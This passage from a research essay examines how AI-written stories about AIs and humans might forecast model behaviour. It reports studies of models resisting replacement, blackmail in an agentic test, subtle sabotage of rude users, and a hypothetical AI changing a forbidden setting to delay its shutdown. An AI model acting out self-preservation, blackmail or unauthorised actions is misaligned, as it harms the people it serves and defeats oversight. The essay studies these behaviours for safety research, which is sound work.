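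If this is right, safety training has shaped invented AI characters less than the model's own character. Stories about invented AIs may therefore exaggerate how badly the model would behave under its own name. They could still be the better guide to how it behaves under a different name, and companies often rename a model in their products. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, for example, the model is called Alex. A researcher who wants to predict whether Alex will resort to blackmail should probably ask for stories about Alex, and ask separately for stories about Claude.

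In the name swap, if safety training shaped the Claude character, a model that identifies with Claude should write a Claude who resists less than other AIs do, even though identification might seem to predict one who clings to existence. A model that had merely learned not to write unflattering things about Claude would produce the same result. Running the agentic task under both names would help separate the two explanations, because a rule against unflattering fiction shouldn't affect what the model does with tools.

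An own-name story also assumes that the model can identify itself by name, and some can't. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two AI names after each. On its public website, GPT-4o matched GPT with the good words and its rivals with the bad ones. The preference disappeared in the API, which researchers normally use. This is apparently because the website's hidden instructions identify the model as ChatGPT and the API doesn't.

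Lehr and colleagues then told models which AI they were, sometimes falsely. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini on 94% of the words when told it was ChatGPT, but on only 0.2% when told it was Gemini. Models even favoured an invented AI called Kingo when told they were Kingo. A Gemini model was less consistent. When it was given a false name, its preference for Gemini over GPT fell to about even but did not reverse.

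Matching words with names is very different from writing a story, but a researcher could use the same method. If GPT writes gentler stories about an AI called GPT, it might identify with that character, or its training data might just describe GPT more favorably. The researcher could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that it is Gemini and repeating the request. The gentler treatment should shift to stories about an AI called Gemini only if it comes from identification.

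### Swapping the roles

Outside fiction, the nearest equivalent of the protagonist control changes the model's role and keeps everything else the same. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 1,000 scenarios, each listing test scores for a company's current AI and a candidate to replace it. The candidate's average score was higher in every scenario, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model advised on every scenario twice, once as the current AI and once as the candidate.

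The scores were the same both times, so a consistent adviser would make the same recommendation. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the deployed system when the model was that system, and replacing the deployed system when the model was the candidate. Choosing at random each time would give a rate of 25%.

Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. Grok 4 Fast reached 77.7% and GPT-5.2 61.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5%. When cast as the deployed system, models often invented drawbacks to switching that the prompt hadn't mentioned, but dismissed the same drawbacks when cast as the candidate. They did this most when the candidate was less than 2 points better, which made the choice more debatable.

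A model may argue differently in each role because it has been given a different side to represent, as a lawyer does when changing clients, so the difference alone doesn't show a desire to survive. To check whether the deployed models were only being cautious about upgrades, Migliarini and colleagues added a neutral role, in which the model compared two systems as an outsider. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which had a self-preservation rate of 76.6%, made the same choice as it did in the neutral role in about 87% of scenarios as the candidate but only 32% as the deployed system. They conclude that the inconsistency comes mainly from models resisting replacement when they are in the deployed role.

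I don't think the neutral role settles this. The candidate was always the better system on average, so an advocate for the candidate would often agree with a neutral judge and an advocate for the deployed system would often disagree, even if both argued equally hard. A human version would be more informative, with the model playing a bookkeeper whose results are slightly worse than an applicant's. If the model argues just as stubbornly for keeping the bookkeeper, it is probably defending whatever role it has been given.

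The researchers also varied how the successor was described. Qwen3-30B has an ordinary version and one that reasons at length before answering:

| Added to the prompt | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a finetuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| The company will also ask a competitor and compare answers | 81.4% | 38.9% |
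| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Migliarini and colleagues take the second row to mean that models resist a break in identity, and resist less when the successor is a continuation of themselves. They may be right, but a finetuned version of the existing system is also likely to be easier to install, which is a good reason to recommend it. Putting the same sentence in the neutral role would test this. The reasoning version's baseline also varied by about 15 points between runs, nearly as much as the apparent effect.

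Other evidence is also consistent with the identity explanation. With real names and published test scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude's scores were stronger than its own. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), a model could influence how its successor was built. When the successor could count as another self, the model made it a continuation of itself about half the time, against the operator's instructions. A story prompt should therefore specify whether the replacement is a newer version of the same AI or a rival company's product. The matching human stories could have the bookkeeper's apprentice take over in one version and a stranger in the other.

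Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate may reflect a habit of deferring to anyone. In the test with real names, it agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with weaker scores. In the main test, it argued against its own role in both positions in 23.7% of scenarios. An AI character that always steps aside could reflect the same habit rather than good judgement about when to step aside.

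### Judging humans and machines

Models may also judge an act differently depending on who commits it, which would affect the narrator's verdict. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) described a vehicle that swerves to avoid another car, loses control and kills a pedestrian. On a ten-point scale of blame, GPT-4 gave a human driver 3.80 and an automated vehicle 6.72. The gap was smaller among human participants, who gave the driver 5.24 and the automated vehicle 6.73. Some of the extra blame may have been aimed at the manufacturer, because the question about the automated vehicle covered both.

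These answers are from 2023, and newer models may differ. If the bias persists, a narrator could condemn an AI for hiding a file and excuse a bookkeeper for doing the same, even if the two characters resist equally often. Coders should compare the narrators' judgments separately from the characters' actions.

A model's preference between humans and machines can even reverse depending on how it is measured. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms on various tasks. All eight trusted the humans more on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. The expert was the better predictor in half the trials,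 but the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks. The main results are from 2024. They are a reason not to assume that a model which writes sympathetically about humans will favour them when it has to choose.

### Human characters who resemble the Assistant

The protagonist control uses the human as a baseline, on the assumption that the model has no special connection to that character. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives good reason to doubt that assumption. The researchers finetuned chat models (trained them a little further) on short stories with only human characters, then tested the Assistant in ordinary conversations.

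In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, or 1.7%, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper stays outwardly friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Another model then played a user asking about topics the stories didn't cover, such as insulin doses and a faulty circuit breaker. When the user turned rude, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate was 0.9%. With polite users, the Assistant never gave harmful advice.

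Some of that 16% might be sycophancy, because a model may abandon safe advice when a user reacts to it angrily. The researchers ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In this test, the GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories made almost no unsafe recommendations. A version trained on 2,000 of them, a third of the total, made unsafe recommendations to rude users between 8% and 64% of the time, depending on the scenario. So human characters clearly can influence the Assistant, but there is weaker evidence that they do so when sabotage stories are less than 2% of the total. That evidence is somewhat stronger for another model, Kimi K2.6, which made unsafe recommendations 3% to 22% of the time after training on 100 sabotage stories, although training on harmless stories alone led to a rate of 13% in one scenario.

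The second experiment concerned a preference that no character ever states. Kimi K2.6 trained on 4,000 stories about people who help with spreadsheets or comfort someone in distress. The advice was always good, but in one set the helper's fingers hesitate over the keyboard when a spreadsheet comes up, and in another they reach for it eagerly. The researchers then asked the Assistant to choose between the two kinds of task:

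| Stories used in training | Chose the spreadsheet task |
|---|---|
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% |
| No sign either way | 43% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% |

The preference also extended to tasks that weren't in the stories. Models trained on stories about spreadsheet lovers chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films 61% of the time, compared with 32% for models trained on stories about spreadsheet haters.

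The researchers next tested which characters influence the Assistant most. They mixed stories about helpful people with stories about dismissive ones, and gave each type a different pointless habit. For example, when someone said "don't", the helpful characters would start talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers swapped the animals in half the runs. The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When instructions made the Assistant dismissive, the pattern reversed. A persona takes on more from characters who resemble it, which the researchers call the affinity effect.

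A character's resemblance to the Assistant seems to depend more on how the character behaves than on whether it is an AI. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans. *Story Imprinting* also cites earlier work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training documents most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in the desert.

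A small gap between AI and human characters is ambiguous. A patient, helpful human bookkeeper may resemble the Assistant as much as a helpful AI does. If so, the model's own tendencies could appear in both characters, and the gap would be near zero even though both sets of stories were informative about the model. Researchers can check this by varying the character's personality as well as whether the character is human or AI. If helpful characters resist in 30% of stories and dismissive ones in 70%, whether human or AI, then the difference comes from personality, and the prompt should specify it.

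### Personas, patterns and the direction of influence

These results are hard to explain with the persona selection model, which treats training as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. A story about two people isn't evidence about the Assistant, and it is hard to think of a familiar type of person who mentions bees when told not to do something. *Story Imprinting* suggests a different mechanism. A helpful character who has just been insulted puts the model into a certain internal state, which training links to sabotage. An insulted Assistant produces a similar state, so it also leads to sabotage.

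Defenders of the persona account can partly answer this by noting that, in most of the experiments, the training examples showed the Assistant writing the stories at a user's request. The examples could therefore be evidence about an Assistant who writes such characters. But a base model trained on the stories as plain text showed much the same affinity effect. The effect in the base model weakened substantially when the researchers mixed in ordinary training text, so it is unclear how much stories matter in the training of commercial models.

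The disagreement affects what a story could reveal. If the Assistant is a coherent character, a story in which a helper takes revenge might be a sign of resentment that would also show up elsewhere. If training only teaches the model to respond a certain way in a certain situation, the same story might reveal only a narrow habit, not the Assistant's general attitude to people.

Either way, the experiments show that stories can change how a model behaves, but they don't show that the stories a model writes reveal how it already behaves. Researchers could test whether they do by training a model to sabotage rude users, using chat transcripts rather than stories. If both the human and AI helpers in its stories then sabotaged rude people more often than those in the original model's stories, the stories would have revealed the habit, but subtracting the human rate from the AI rate would hide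 it.

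## Comparing a base model with the chat model trained from it

Another way to estimate the influence of genre is to compare a chat model's stories with those of its base model, the version not yet trained to be an assistant. Given the opening of a story about an AI that engineers are about to switch off, the base model should continue it much as such stories usually go in its training text. The chat model learned from the same text, so any difference between their continuations must come from the chat model's later training or from how the researcher ran the comparison.

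The researcher writes an opening that stops just before the AI makes a decision. For example, an AI that schedules a hospital's operations reads that the hospital will shut it down on Friday. Each model continues the opening 100 times, and coders score the continuations without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the AI resists shutdown in 70% of the base model's stories and 20% of the chat model's. The researcher treats the base model's 70% as an estimate of the rate expected from genre, and the chat model's rate is 50 points lower.

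### What a 50-point shift could mean

The 50-point shift could have appeared because safety training changed the model's disposition, because training made all of the model's fiction calmer, or because the chat model avoids writing dark stories regardless of how it would act itself.

Training does make fiction calmer. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off 3,353 human-written stories at several points and had four versions of the same model, OLMo 32B, continue them. One version was the base model, and the others came from successive stages of its later training. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence. These are the results for stories from *The New Yorker*:

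| Who continued the story | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Final chat model | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

Although these stories were not chosen for having AIs in them, conflict fell sixfold from the base model to the final chat model. The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, perhaps because emotionally charged genres are over-represented on the web. If it exaggerates resistance to shutdown in the same way, 70% overestimates what a reader of such stories would expect.

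Odds are a better way to compare these shifts than percentage points. In the invented example, the rate of resistance falls from 70% in the base model's stories (odds of 70 to 30) to 20% in the chat model's (odds of 20 to 80), which cuts the odds to about a ninth. The fall in conflict from 47% to 7.5% cuts the odds to about an eleventh. Calmer writing could therefore explain the whole shift in resistance, although an angry sentence is different from a plot in which an AI escapes.

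Odds also let us compare models with different starting rates. A base model with a 40% rate can't fall by 50 points. If training reduced its odds by the same factor of nine, its rate would drop to about 7%, which is only 33 points lower but an equally strong effect. Comparing odds also fits the persona selection model, in which each training example multiplies the odds of one persona against another.

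The human protagonist is a useful control here too. Suppose the bookkeeper who is about to lose her job resists in 55% of the base model's stories and 15% of the chat model's. Her odds of resisting fall to about a seventh of what they were, compared with a ninth for the AI, so most of the shift isn't specific to AI characters.

Refusals are harder to deal with. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that leading models routinely refuse to write stories that illustrate bad character traits, so the researchers had to draft theirs with a version of Llama that had been modified not to refuse. *special persona training hyperstition progress report 2*, which describes generating 40,000 stories about benevolent beings, reports that it was tricky to get models to write even stories that taught opposition to racism, because the obvious antagonist would be a very racist man.

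Testing an uncensored copy of the chat model would partly show whether refusal explains the original's lower rate of resistance. If the copy's AI characters resist about 70% of the time, it probably does. If they still resist only 20% of the time, refusal is a poor explanation. Removing refusals may change other things about a model, so a rate in between would be hard to interpret.

Later training doesn't always make a model more accepting of shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises results from Perez and colleagues (2023), who gave models written questions and found that a preference for avoiding shutdown became stronger with more reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of turning base models into assistants. Those models were from an earlier generation, and companies have since changed their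 training. Still, a researcher shouldn't assume that all the resistance comes from the base model and that later training only removes it.

### The two models don't get the same prompt

A chat model is trained to respond to requests inside a template that marks who is speaking, while a base model is trained only to continue text. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), for instance, gave base models only the text so far, with no instructions, and let them continue from the last speaker's name. If a researcher gives the base model only the opening of a story but asks the chat model to "continue this story", the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the request.

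Li, Zhu and colleagues had this problem at the step from the base model to the first stage of chat training, where they say both the training and the format changed. Variety also dropped most at that step, with the spread of writing styles going from about six times as wide as in the human stories to slightly narrower. The later stages all used the same format, so differences between them are easier to interpret.

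A few words of prompting can change a base model's output a great deal. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked base models to complete metaphors. Given a plain sentence to finish, the base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Adding a few example metaphors to the prompt also made its answers more alike, and examples about nature produced more metaphors about nature.

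The 70% in the invented example applies to one particular opening. An opening in the style of a thriller might produce 90%, and one in the style of a company newsletter 40%, so the researcher should use many openings and report the range. It also helps to make the two models' formats more similar. Before companies had chat models, researchers could get a rough assistant out of a base model by first showing it sample conversations, and Marks and colleagues mention a prompt with fourteen of them. With such a prompt, the base model could receive the same request for a story as the chat model. But it would then be imitating an assistant who writes stories, so its rate would no longer measure only the effect of the genre.

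### What base models write about future AIs

A base model's output can be untidy. In an informal experiment with DeepSeek V3.1, the experimenter gave the base model a line introducing a conversation between a human and a future AI, called Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5, and collected 50 continuations for each name. Many were incoherent, and a few turned into stories about AI or extracts from papers.

In the coherent conversations, the future AIs mostly behaved like present ones. They explained how a pendulum works, helped with code, comforted users and praised vague scientific theories. Some claimed to be conscious. A handful acted like film villains, such as a Grok that plotted an assassination with a domineering user, but this generally happened after the text had cast the AI as a villain or treated it as one. The experimenter had another model judge whether each AI was well behaved, then discarded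 the judgements because some were very inaccurate, so there is no rate of villainy to compare with a chat model's.

A base model's predictions about how an AI will behave depend on what kind of document the model seems to be continuing. The prompt here looked like a chat log, and AIs in chat logs are usually helpful. Given the opening of a science-fiction story, the same model might well predict that the AI will rebel. These results therefore don't mean that a base model predicts harmless behavior from AIs in general.

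In some of the conversations, the supposed human was clearly another language model, which suggests that the training text already contained many chatbot conversations. A recent base model has therefore learned something about the Assistant before any chat training, and this may affect its stories. Fortier and colleagues suspected something similar of Qwen3, whose base version needed less prompting than the others before its metaphors became repetitive. A base model trained only on text from before chatbots were common would give a better estimate of the genre as it was then, though it would probably write worse stories.

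It is also unclear which of the base model's characters to use as the baseline. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of chat models that corresponds to the Assistant. When two base models were pushed in that direction, they began describing themselves as helpful kinds of people would. This suggests that the Assistant develops mainly from helpful people in the training text and picks up other associations, including being an AI, later. If so, the base model's stories about a conscientious human colleague might be a better baseline for the chat model than its stories about computers.

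### Missing stories and repeated ones

Incoherent samples and refusals both leave gaps, and the gaps can be large enough to matter. Suppose the base model's 100 continuations include 40 that drift off into something else, and the AI resists in 42 of the other 60. That gives the 70%. Suppose the chat model refuses 25 times and writes 75 stories, of which 15 contain resistance, which gives the 20%. The missing cases could all have gone either way:

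| | Usable stories | Resistance in usable stories | Lowest possible rate over all 100 | Highest possible rate over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 42 (70%) | 42% | 82% |
| Chat model | 75 | 15 (20%) | 15% | 40% |

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 67 points. Neither extreme is likely, but if the chat model refuses mainly when a story is turning dark, its true rate is closer to 40% than to 20%.

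A chat model's stories tend to resemble one another. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, generated 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. For models trained with RLHF, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in an average of about 60% of the responses to a prompt. These models seemed to follow a hidden outline, repeating the same passages in the same order with some variety in between. They were also worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text, even after further training on such text. A chat model is therefore a poor substitute for a base model when a researcher wants to know what usually happens in a genre.

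Newer studies also found that variety falls after post-training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" written by base models and their chat versions. The chat models' stories varied much less in features such as setting, genre and the main character's name, and larger chat models were generally less varied than smaller ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed several versions of Olmo 3 through training and found that the stage at which variety disappeared depended on the training data, and that making the models write out their reasoning did not cause the loss.

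This affects how many stories a researcher needs. Suppose each model writes 10 stories for each of 10 openings. Stories from one opening are related, much as models from one family are, so a similar correction applies. If outcomes for the same opening correlate at 0.2 for the base model, its 100 stories give about as much information as 36 independent ones (100 / 2.8). If they correlate at 0.8 for the chat model, its 100 stories give about as much as 12 (100 / 8.2). If the chat model's AI characters resist in 20% of its stories, they may resist occasionally whatever the opening, or nearly always after two of the ten openings and never after the rest. Using more openings, rather than more stories from the same ones, would help to tell these apart.

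Researchers disagree about where the repeated material comes from. Fortier and colleagues think that chat training mostly brings out patterns the base model already had. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich to the training data, the model still wrote about rivers. It took five to seven copies of such an odd metaphor before the model used it. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in chat models' stories to preference data, the human or automated ratings used in later training. If chat training adds plot conventions, the base model's rate won't reflect them, and a researcher could mistake one for a disposition.

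### When there is no base model to test

Outsiders cannot run this comparison on many leading systems because the companies have not released the base models. The base version is often missing even for chat models with public weights. *The Assistant Axis* could use open base versions for only two of the chat models it studied, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B.

Base models from different companies behave alike only some of the time, so a researcher who borrows one can't rely on the assumption that they all learned from much the same internet. When Fortier and colleagues used the "Happy to help" prompt, the base versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen all favoured a shadow as the metaphor for doubt and a bridge for language. But Llama described time as a river, while the other two described it as a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers. Base models might similarly agree on how a story about a doomed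 robot ends but disagree on the ending of one about a doomed scheduling system.

An easier substitute is to ask the chat model how often the AI resists in published stories that open this way. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models described a range of human opinions more accurately than they could reproduce it by sampling. If the same is true of plots, a chat model that always writes an AI gracefully handing over control might still correctly report that most authors wouldn't. Nobody seems to have tested this for stories about AI, and the model's estimates would have to be checked against a collection of published stories.

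### When genre helps cause the act

The pretraining prior may shape what a model does as well as what it writes, so genre isn't only a source of error. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the persona account, in which later training builds the Assistant from fragments of many speakers in the training text, and the Assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain. If some of the fragments depict rogue AIs, they could influence both the model's stories and its behaviour as an agent.

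*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) is the best-known statement of the worry that a model which learns from text predicting that AIs will misbehave becomes more likely to misbehave. TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He later called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, but thought the mechanism was probably real. He noted that much of the misbehaviour seen in models closely matches what people had predicted online. This may be because the predictions were right, because researchers find only what they look for, or because the predictions helped cause the behaviour.

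In one case with an identifiable source, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier Anthropic study during training, probably because its training data included the study's published transcripts. Anthropic took extra measures to remove the behaviour. The transcripts were research material and not fiction, so the genres that influence a model may include safety papers and blog posts as well as novels.

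### Changing the stories to change the behaviour

Anthropic tested the idea in *Teaching Claude why*. It had considered three explanations for the blackmail by Claude 4 models. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, another part of training might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled from its pretraining prior. Anthropic now thinks the gap was largely responsible, which fits its view that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story.

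If this is right, changing what a model expects from stories about AI should change its behaviour in the test. Anthropic trained a base model on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of plainly fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution. The stories weren't written to resemble the blackmail scenario or the other tests. After ordinary chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one trained without the stories.

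A larger experiment combined documents about the constitution with stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic also added about 12,000 stories whose characters showed good "mental health" by setting boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Many of these stories were about ordinary conversations with users. Adding the 12,000 stories reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In separate experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning.

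This is good evidence that fiction in the training data can affect what a model does in a test of this kind, but weaker evidence that the model takes the test for a story. The new stories narrated the characters' reasons for acting well, so they may have taught the model something about ethics that would help in any setting. The results also don't show how much of the fall from 65% to 19% came from the stories and how much from the other documents. Anthropic doesn't know what makes the stories work, and thinks any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. Stories about kind people might work too, since the human characters in *Story Imprinting* changed how the Assistant behaved. Training on an equal amount of fiction about an unrelated subject would be a useful control.

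Anthropic also cautions that the experiments mostly used its small and medium-sized models, that the tests cover only a few scenarios, and that other companies might get different results with their own training methods. Anthropic doesn't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

### Training models with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further in *Alignment Pretraining* and varied the text about AI from the start of training. Their models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, differed only in this respect. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed about 9% of the data, including most discussion of AI and mentions of hostile machines such as HAL 9000. Others were trained with extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well when the stakes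 were high. These documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

The models then answered questions that described a dilemma and offered two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action, before and after identical chat training:

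| Text about AI | Base model | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad-AI documents only at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9% | 13% |

The evidence that good examples help is stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. The researchers held out a second set of questions that none of their documents covered. On these, good-AI documents still cut the base model's rate from 40% to 6%, while bad-AI documents throughout training left it at 40%. Removing AI text lowered it to 22%, which supports the view that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse.

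The model that saw documents about bad AIs throughout training was slightly worse than the ordinary one before chat training, but better afterwards. So a base model that predicts that AIs will behave badly doesn't always become a chat model that behaves badly. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

Fiction on its own did poorly in these experiments, working much less well than the short, direct documents. The researchers tried both classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, and long stories about a virtuous being that the model was later told it was. The writer who supplied stories for this work became more pessimistic that fiction could give an AI good character, and suggested trying something as simple and repetitive as programmes for toddlers.

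Anthropic had better results with fiction, and several differences could explain this. Its models were more capable, its stories focused on the characters' reasons, and it measured behavior in simulated agentic scenarios. Tice and colleagues used two-option questions because their models were too small to work as agents. They also trained only one model of each kind, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Their results are mainly evidence about how text about AI affects a model's answers, and those effects may not carry over to its actions.

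A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article made much the same argument as Hinton, and applied it to fictional AIs as well as real ones. If the argument is right, a model's stories and actions would agree because both follow the logic of the situation. That may be part of the explanation for current models, but it can't be all of it. When Tice and colleagues kept the dilemmas the same and changed only the training text, the base models' rate of bad choices ranged from 9% to 74%.

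### Forecasting an act and explaining it

Someone who only wants to forecast whether a model will resist replacement doesn't need to know why its stories predict its actions. Similarly, insurers can charge young drivers more because they have more accidents, without knowing whether the cause is inexperience or recklessness, though a driving instructor would need to know. If rogue-AI fiction makes a model both write about escapes and attempt them, its stories are useful warnings, even though the genre explains the connection.

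Subtracting the base model's rate can remove this warning. The figures from Tice and colleagues illustrate the problem, although they concern answers to questions. Suppose the rates after chat training matched how often the models would misbehave as agents. The worst model, at 46%, would then be the one that saw bad-AI documents at the end of its training. It also improved the most during chat training, by 28 points. The best model, which saw good-AI documents throughout, got 4 points worse. Ranking the models by their change from the base rate would therefore put the worst model first and the best model last.

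Subtracting the base model's rate matters only when base rates differ, because taking the same number from every score leaves the ranking and the correlation unchanged. Some of those differences will be noise from prompts and incoherent samples. That noise is worth removing, but subtracting one noisy rate from another adds noise instead. Other differences will reflect how strongly each model learned the genre, which may be what predicts its behaviour.

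For forecasting, it is better to let the data decide how much the base rate should count:

predicted misconduct = a + b × (chat model's story rate) + c × (base model's story rate)

The researcher estimates a, b and c from models whose behaviour is already known. Subtraction fixes c at −b. If c is positive, a base model that writes darker stories is an additional warning sign. If c is near zero, the base model can be left out. With only a dozen related models, the estimates would be very rough, and the researcher would need to check the forecasts on models not used in the fitting.

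The base model's rate also differs from general knowledge of the genre. Anyone who has seen a few films can guess that a doomed AI in a story will fight back, but that guess is the same for every model. Researchers have to sample a particular base model to learn how likely it is to write that outcome. If stories predict a model's actions better than the genre-based guess does, they provide information specific to that model, even if they add nothing to what the base model's rate already predicts.

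To explain why a model acted as it did, researchers need experiments that change the suspected cause, as Anthropic did when it changed the stories in training. The explanation affects what a company should do. If a model resists replacement because its instructions read like the start of a thriller, plainer instructions might be enough to prevent the resistance. If it would resist even with plain instructions, the company has to change the model.

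## Changing the genre while keeping the dilemma fixed

A researcher can test how much a model's choices depend on the way a story is told by giving it the same dilemma in several genres, keeping the facts, options and stakes fixed. If the AI character fights its replacement in a thriller but accepts it in a children's tale, something about the thriller made the character more likely to fight.

Suppose an AI schedules ferries for a small company. On Tuesday it reads a staff memo, which says that a new system will replace it on Friday. It can prepare its files for the handover, write to the operations manager to object, or postpone the switch by changing a setting that it has no permission to touch. The story could open like this:

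| Genre | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Thriller | It was Tuesday, rain was coming in over the harbour, and the memo gave the ferry scheduler until Friday, when a new system would take its place. |
| Workplace comedy | On Tuesday the ferry scheduler found out that a new system would replace it on Friday, from a memo that was mainly about fish in the staff fridge. |
| Children's tale | Once upon a time, on a Tuesday, a little ferry scheduler read in a memo that a new scheduler would come on Friday to do its job. |
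| Incident report | On Tuesday the ferry scheduling system read a staff memo, which stated that a new system would replace it on Friday. |

The rest of the opening describes the three options in the same order, and the model continues from there. Mentioning the setting probably makes resistance more common in every version, so the versions can still be compared.

### What has to stay the same

The four sentences report the same events but suggest different things. In the thriller, "gave the ferry scheduler until Friday" turns a date into a deadline. The fish make the replacement seem trivial, and "little" makes the scheduler sound like a child in need of protection. Even the incident report isn't neutral. People write incident reports when something has gone wrong, so a model might continue with a malfunction. A routine handover log would be more neutral.

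A strict definition of "the same dilemma" exists for games. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call a retelling payoff-equivalent if every action in the original has exactly one counterpart in the retelling, and the counterparts lead to the same payoffs. For two players who choose actions a₁ and a₂, this means

uᵢᶠ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

where uᵢ is player i's payoff in the original game, uᵢᶠ is the payoff in retelling f, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ match the original actions to the retold ones. The thriller can therefore call the forbidden option "locking the new machine out of the harbour" as long as it has the same results as changing the setting.

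A story is harder to hold fixed than a game because it rarely states its payoffs. These are some of the ways a retelling of the ferry story could go wrong:

| What must stay the same | How a retelling could change it |
|---|---|
| The options | The comedy adds a friend in accounts who could help |
| The results of each option | The thriller implies that the company will delete the old system |
| Permission | The children's tale leaves out the rule about the setting |
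| The chance of discovery | A scene at night suggests that nobody is watching |
| What the AI knows | The thriller lets the AI overhear a phone call |

Researchers can catch such changes by giving each version to readers who haven't seen the others and don't know the study's purpose. The readers write down what the AI can do, what each choice would lead to, how likely the company is to notice, and how bad replacement would be for the AI. If readers of the thriller put the chance of discovery at 20% and readers of the handover log put it at 70%, the researchers have to rewrite one of them. The readers should also name the genre, because if they can't tell the thriller from the log, similar results for the two wouldn't show whether genre matters.

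Published checks are usually less strict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite them without altering the moral conflict. Two reviewers audited 100 of the rewrites. Both judged that all 100 preserved the core conflict, and 94% passed every check, including whether the text was natural and whether anything else had changed. But a reviewer can agree that the conflict is the same without noticing that one version makes discovery more likely.

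The same study shows how to separate the effect of a retelling from noise. Four models judged who was at fault in each post. When a model judged an identical post again, its verdict changed 4% to 13% of the time. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3%. A study of genre needs similar baselines, with some stories generated by rerunning an identical prompt and others from a prompt with trivial edits. It also needs several thrillers, because with only one, researchers couldn't tell whether the genre or an incidental detail, such as rain, caused a difference.

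### Keavney's two-by-two design

In *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, Mark Keavney (2025) proposed a simple experiment to test whether models carry the rogue-AI trope from fiction into real situations. He wasn't suggesting that misbehaving models think they are in a story.

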